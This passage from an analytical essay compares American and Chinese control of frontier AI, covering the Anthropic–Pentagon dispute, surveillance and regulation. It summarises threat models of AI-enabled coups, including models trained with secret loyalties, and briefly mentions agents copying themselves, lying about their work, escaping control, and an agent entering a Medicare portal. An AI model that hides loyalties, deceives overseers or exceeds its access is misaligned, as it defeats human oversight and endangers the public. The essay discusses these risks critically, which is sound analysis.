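| Independent expert | 80% | 20% | 80% |
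| Company that profits from the claim | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Company that would say it regardless | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Company that loses money by saying it | 50% | 5% | 91% |

The 54% comes from a hypothetical set of 200 worlds, with the claim true in 100 and false in the other 100. The company that profits makes the claim in 95 of the worlds where it is true and 80 of those where it is false, so the claim is true in 95 of the 175 worlds where the company makes it.

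The listener's confidence never falls below 50%, even when the company would say the same thing whether or not it was true. So it is also a mistake to decide that China must be harmless because Anthropic calls it dangerous. Several companies making the same claim adds little evidence, because they may all be making it for the same reason.

The speaker's interest matters most when the listener has to take a claim on trust. Anyone can examine Aschenbrenner's reasoning about the value of a lead, or look up a CAISI test result, without trusting the person who cites it. Anthropic's account of how much Chinese labs have copied from Claude is much harder to check, because Anthropic holds most of the records. A company's interest can also affect what it leaves out. The "2028" paper, for example, has no scenario in which America leads and disaster follows anyway.

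### What the companies have given up

Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone insincere. Anthropic gave up revenue when it stopped selling Claude to Chinese-owned companies, and a company only pretending to worry about China would have had reason to keep that revenue. But the ban also made it harder for Chinese competitors to train their models on Claude's answers, and it probably made Anthropic more credible when it asked Washington to restrict those competitors. The ban is strong evidence of sincerity only if it cost Anthropic more than those benefits were worth, which outsiders can't easily work out.

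Many of Anthropic's other positions reveal less about its motives because they serve both safety and profit. Chip controls, for example, hold back its competitors. In May 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark said that DeepSeek was overhyped and wasn't a threat, according to The Cairo Review. That suggests he wasn't trying to invent a Chinese threat. But he added that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power, which is an argument for chip controls.

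Letting outside evaluators into the company is more of a sacrifice, since they may find something embarrassing. Its value as a signal depends on who chooses the evaluators. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI and now works at Transluce, told the Associated Press that the companies were planning to pick their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight by CAISI. Amodei has also proposed a law that would let the government block the release of a dangerous model. Such a law could hurt Anthropic badly, but proposing it carries little risk while Congress shows no sign of passing it.

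Security is a harder test. A lab that believes it would be a disaster for China to steal a frontier model should be willing to sacrifice a lot to prevent it. Yet Anthropic doesn't promise in its 2026 policy to stop training models that Chinese spies could steal. Competition may excuse this, but Anthropic's behaviour still doesn't confirm that it fears theft as much as its essays suggest.

Individuals have sometimes given up more. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 and called for a pause in AI development to stop superhuman systems from escaping their makers' control. His resignation and Kokotajlo's are good evidence that some insiders sincerely fear AI, but they don't support the safer-hands argument, because both men were worried about what American companies were building. Aschenbrenner's investment firm, by contrast, profits if his forecasts are right, though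 he may have started it because he believed them.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the companies

People can worry about Chinese state repression without trusting any AI company. Journalists, researchers and Uyghur exiles had described the surveillance in Xinjiang before Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. AI Now accepts in its 2023 report that the Chinese government's record of surveillance is "well documented". That admission deserves extra weight because it makes AI Now's own case harder to argue.

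According to the same AI Now report, China has passed data protection laws and its regulators have fined Alibaba and Tencent under antitrust law, so the common claim by American lobbyists that Chinese companies can do whatever they like with people's data is exaggerated. These rules restrict companies, and AI Now doesn't claim that they protect citizens from the state.

There is less independent evidence on whether Chinese labs can control their models, so the testers' interests matter more on that question. The companies' interests matter most when they recommend what to do about China. Each company has concluded that the national interest requires a policy that would help its own business. OpenAI wants freer use of copyrighted work, Anthropic wants restrictions on the Chinese labs that undercut its prices, and Nvidia wants to sell more chips.

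## Would Western-controlled AI be less abused and easier to correct?

Americans have good reason to expect less abuse from AI if their own government controls it than if China's does, because American courts, journalists and voters have sometimes stopped abuses at home. People in other countries have less reason, since American law protects them far less. The protections worked only partly even for a rich American company in 2026, when the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to allow two uses of its model.

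### What China has done with AI

The best evidence of how the Chinese government might use powerful AI is what it did with much weaker software in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the code in an app used by police there. The app fed a central system that gathered personal data and picked out people for investigation. Using too much electricity, avoiding the front door or keeping away from neighbours could count as suspicious. Police questioned the people the system picked out and sent some to camps. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups might amount to crimes against humanity.

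The system still needed officers to knock on doors and fill in forms. Anthropic argues that such technology already allowed repression on a scale people alone could not have achieved, and that frontier AI would make it cheaper and more pervasive. This seems right, because a modern model could read everyone's messages instead of checking their electricity use.

Chinese companies have taken part. In 2020 the research group IPVM found a Huawei document about testing face-recognition software that could send the police a "Uyghur alarm". Huawei said it was only a test.

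Anthropic also says the Chinese army is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to help with cyberattacks. In October 2025 Reuters reported similar military interest in DeepSeek, based on procurement notices, patents and research papers, though it couldn't establish whether all the products existed. This is good evidence that the Chinese army wants AI, but it doesn't show that China differs from America, whose military also wants it.

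### What America has done with it

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) mentions Claude's use in "various military operations". Anthropic, Google and xAI each won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and OpenAI had won one of the same size in June.

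Anthropic made a version of Claude called Claude Gov for national security work. By January 2026, its terms allowed the Pentagon to use the model for foreign intelligence analysis, cyberattacks and some kinds of intelligence collection. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. But Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits, so it relied on the Pentagon's honesty.

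American agencies have also spied on their own citizens. Starting in 2001, the National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the programme in 2013, and the government charged him with espionage. Two years later an appeals court ruled the programme unlawful and Congress ended it. Outsiders were able to correct this abuse, which they have not managed in Xinjiang, but secrecy had kept them from objecting for more than a decade.

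Agencies can still buy large amounts of personal data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant. AI makes this data more useful because it can combine millions of scattered records that no human staff would have time to read.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei argued in emails that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

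On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power". He said that if Anthropic didn't give in by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that the company was essential to national security.

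Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

The published record doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. The Pentagon may have objected on principle to a supplier setting limits. But a promise to do only what is lawful is not very reassuring when the law lets agencies buy data they would need a warrant to collect themselves.

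On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after it had already taken two of the three measures against the company. The judge also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and had told the company "we are very close here".

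Anthropic lost a separate case on September 25, when an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law was about what the company does, not why. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

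The Pentagon has cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing Claude, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

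The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports the Pentagon, arguing that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology is a danger even if it means no harm. This is a serious argument, since nobody elected Amodei. But Anthropic had offered to leave, and the California judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but objected to it punishing Anthropic.

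The case supports the safer-hands argument in one respect. An AI company publicly refused its own country's military, sued, and won in one court. Former judges, retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on its side. DeepSeek seems unlikely to challenge the Chinese army in the same way.

But neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The California judge protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government, but did not protect the public against the two uses Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's refusal also covered only its own model, and Hegseth had said that other suppliers were available. Americans will have a dependable limit on surveillance only if Congress passes one.

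### Other checks in 2026

Several other institutions responded to the year's AI incidents or had new powers over the companies.

| Check | What came of it in 2026 | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An inquiry into AI companies | Documents and testimony; it can also sue companies |
| US Senate | An inquiry | Documents and testimony |
| Australian parliament | A hearing | Little from a company based abroad |
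| State laws, such as Illinois's SB 315 | New duties for AI companies | Compliance, usually through fines |
| European Union | Powers over general-purpose models | Information, access for testing, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| White House accord of September 29 | Promises by technology companies | Nothing, because it is voluntary |

An inquiry can reveal facts a company would rather hide, but it corrects nothing until it leads to an order, a law or a change in the company's conduct. The Australian hearing also came months after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal there.

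State laws have more force, though the penalties can be small. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that hopes to be worth $2 trillion. If the state's lawsuit against OpenAI succeeds, it could cost the company more.

The EU can fine companies even if the US government objects, and fines for the largest could run to billions. But the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not have helped in the dispute over Claude.

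Most of these checks apply to companies. They may catch a lab that hides a dangerous test result, but they are much less effective against a government that misuses a model it bought from the lab. The FTC, for example, is a poor defence against a president, who appoints its members. In 2026 the courts were the main check on the government, and they disagreed with each other.

### China's rules restrict the companies

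China is ahead of America in one respect, because many of its rules on AI are compulsory. Mint describes a framework covering algorithms, generative AI, synthetic content and agents, in which the government imposes many of the safeguards instead of relying on company promises. Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, while American regulators mostly have to ask companies to hold one back. If a reckless company wants to release a product too early, a Chinese regulator may be better placed to stop it.

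But the rules have large gaps. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover models that a lab uses only internally. They also require those services to uphold "core socialist values", so a regulator could use the same power to stop a model because it is truthful as well as because it is dangerous.

More importantly, no independent body in China can enforce the rules against the state. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and the Party censors the press. A Uyghur family that suspects that a relative was sent to a camp because of an algorithm can't sue the police or safely take the story to a newspaper. Most of what the world knows about the Xinjiang system comes from exiles, leaked files and foreign researchers. This difference between the two countries is large and well documented, and it doesn't depend on any AI company's claims.

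### Could a small group seize power in a democracy?

The American advantage may not last if AI lets a few people escape the checks on their power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, made this case in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Like Amodei, they point out that would-be dictators depend on people who may refuse their orders. If AI systems could do those people's work, a president, a general or the head of an AI company might be able to seize power with almost no human help.

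They describe three ways in which this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. The government or the army then adopts it, and the hidden loyalty may spread if that model helps to build its successors.
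- **Exclusive access.** A few people control much better AI than anyone else has, and use it to plan a takeover, develop weapons or hack the systems that would stop them.

Supporters of the safer-hands argument can answer that China doesn't need a coup to reach this result, because a small group already holds power there and AI could help it keep power permanently. In a democracy, a would-be dictator first has to get past courts, elections, state governments and an army that swears loyalty to the constitution. Supporters might therefore prefer to start from a democracy, even if these obstacles could fail.

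This is a good answer about the two countries' starting points, but it doesn't address exclusive access. Proponents of the safer-hands argument recommend a large American lead, and the larger the lead, the fewer people have the best AI. If one company or one government project holds that lead, the result is the condition that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Export controls don't spread that power within America.

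Their remedies include testing models for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with a coup, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. The Pentagon dispute shows why companies might hesitate to adopt the second remedy. The appeals court counted the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude as evidence of a supply chain risk. Refusing to help with a coup is easier to defend, since no lawful contract could require such help, but a company might still fear that an angry official could cite the refusal as a reason to ban it. Congress could remove that doubt by requiring military AI to refuse plainly illegal orders.

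### The companies as a danger

Amodei concedes that AI companies, including his own, are a danger. In the essay that Axios previewed, he notes that they control large data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He warns that they could use their products to "brainwash" those users. He also describes the money to be made from AI as a trap that makes the technology very hard to restrain.

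Even without a conspiracy, a company could adjust a popular chatbot to describe one candidate slightly more favorably, and few users would notice. An outsider would need to compare thousands of answers to detect the change, and the company could say it was an accident.

A democratic government can regulate its companies, which is the usual reply, but in 2026 the federal government relied largely on a voluntary accord. In the Anthropic case, it used its power to remove two limits on the government's own conduct, which did nothing to reduce the company's influence over the public. Companies and governments can restrain each other, as Anthropic briefly restrained the government, but the public would lose both protections if they struck a bargain in which the state got obedient models and the company got contracts and light regulation.

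Chinese companies are less free to become rival centres of power, because the Party would not tolerate it. That reduces the danger from a rogue executive. But it also means that if a model shapes public opinion in China, it will probably do so on the government's behalf, and that no Chinese company could refuse the army as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. So Amodei's concession weakens the claim that Western AI is in safe hands more than it weakens the claim that it is in safer hands than Chinese AI.

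### Would the Party stop a rogue system sooner?

Critics can point to Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's elite politics. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the Chinese Communist Party fears somebody, abroad or within its own ranks, will use AI to take its power. He said the Party therefore wants a way to stop everything, and considers this as important as the AI itself. In America, by contrast, he said nearly every company invests as fast as it can.

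Shih expects the Party to put people in government agencies and companies to "put their foot on the brake". He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters already has a person or team who can shut its systems down, since every major Chinese internet company has one.

If he is right, the trait that makes the Party most dangerous as an owner of AI could make it safer when AI escapes control. A Chinese official wouldn't have to argue with a company's lawyers about whether the government could shut down a data centre, while an American official might spend days doing so.

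One weakness of this argument is that Shih infers that DeepSeek has such a team from what other companies do, and hasn't reported seeing it. Another is the kind of problem the team would look for. When Patel asked what would make it act, Shih's first example was a flood of material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. People who check what a model publishes for forbidden content could easily miss an agent that was quietly copying itself or lying about its work.

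The people who can halt AI development also need to understand it. Shih himself says that some Chinese leaders owe their promotion more to Xi's trust than to their record. One example he gives is the vice-premier He Lifeng, whom he blames for an enormous property bubble in Tianjin. Shih thinks much better of Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier he expects to be in charge of AI.

Patel also objected that the Chinese government encouraged companies to adopt DeepSeek's models after their success, and that companies did so as fast as they could. Shih agreed that the Party wants to develop AI and will spend heavily on it. A government can want both to restrain AI and to develop it quickly, and nobody yet knows which this one would choose when the two conflict.

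The start of the Covid-19 pandemic shows that the Party can suppress warnings but also act quickly. In early January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new disease, and punishing him made the government slow to heed the warning. On January 23 the government locked down the whole city of 11 million people, which few democracies could have done as quickly.

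An AI accident might go the same way. The Party might well act faster than Washington if a system caused visible trouble and could still be stopped. But if the first sign was an engineer's private suspicion, the engineer would have a better chance of being heard in America, though OpenAI's staff also missed or misread early warnings in 2026. Shih's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that China would let a rogue system run, but a weak reason to prefer that China build the system. It would be a stronger reason if Chinese labs had shown that they could detect a rogue system in time.

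### People in neither country

Most people live in neither America nor China and vote for neither government. Much of what makes the American political system safer for Americans doesn't protect people in other countries, so the comparison between the two systems is different for them.

The terms for Claude Gov protect Americans more than foreigners. Anthropic risked its government business to protect Americans from mass surveillance, but the same terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and attack foreign computers. American law similarly allows intelligence agencies to target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. People outside the United States might reasonably doubt that they are safer with a model whose maker promised only not to help spy on Americans.

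Foreigners who can't vote in America can still benefit from its openness. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services the next month. Palestinians gained something from a free press and a company worried about its reputation, but they had no right to that result, and Microsoft decided how far to go.

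Governments outside the West don't always share the Western view of China's record. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the UN report on Xinjiang, with 11 countries abstaining. Some of those governments depend on Chinese trade or dislike scrutiny of their own prisons, so the vote is poor evidence of what their citizens think. But it does show that countries outside the West don't all agree that democracies should lead.

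Such countries may care more about being able to use AI without anyone's permission. Trump's order of February 27 cut an American company off from the whole federal government in an afternoon, and a foreign customer would have had no First Amendment claim against a similar order. A Chinese open-weight model, once downloaded, keeps working whatever the Chinese or US government decides. But criminals can download the model too, and people in poorer countries may have the weakest defences against them.

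The danger of losing control is different, because an AI system that no one could stop would threaten people in Nairobi as much as people in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Countries outside the race therefore have a strong interest in slowing it, whoever is ahead, but little power to do so. The EU can fine companies that want to sell to its 450 million people, and the Netherlands and Taiwan make equipment and chips that the leading labs need, but Kenya has nothing comparable to bargain with.
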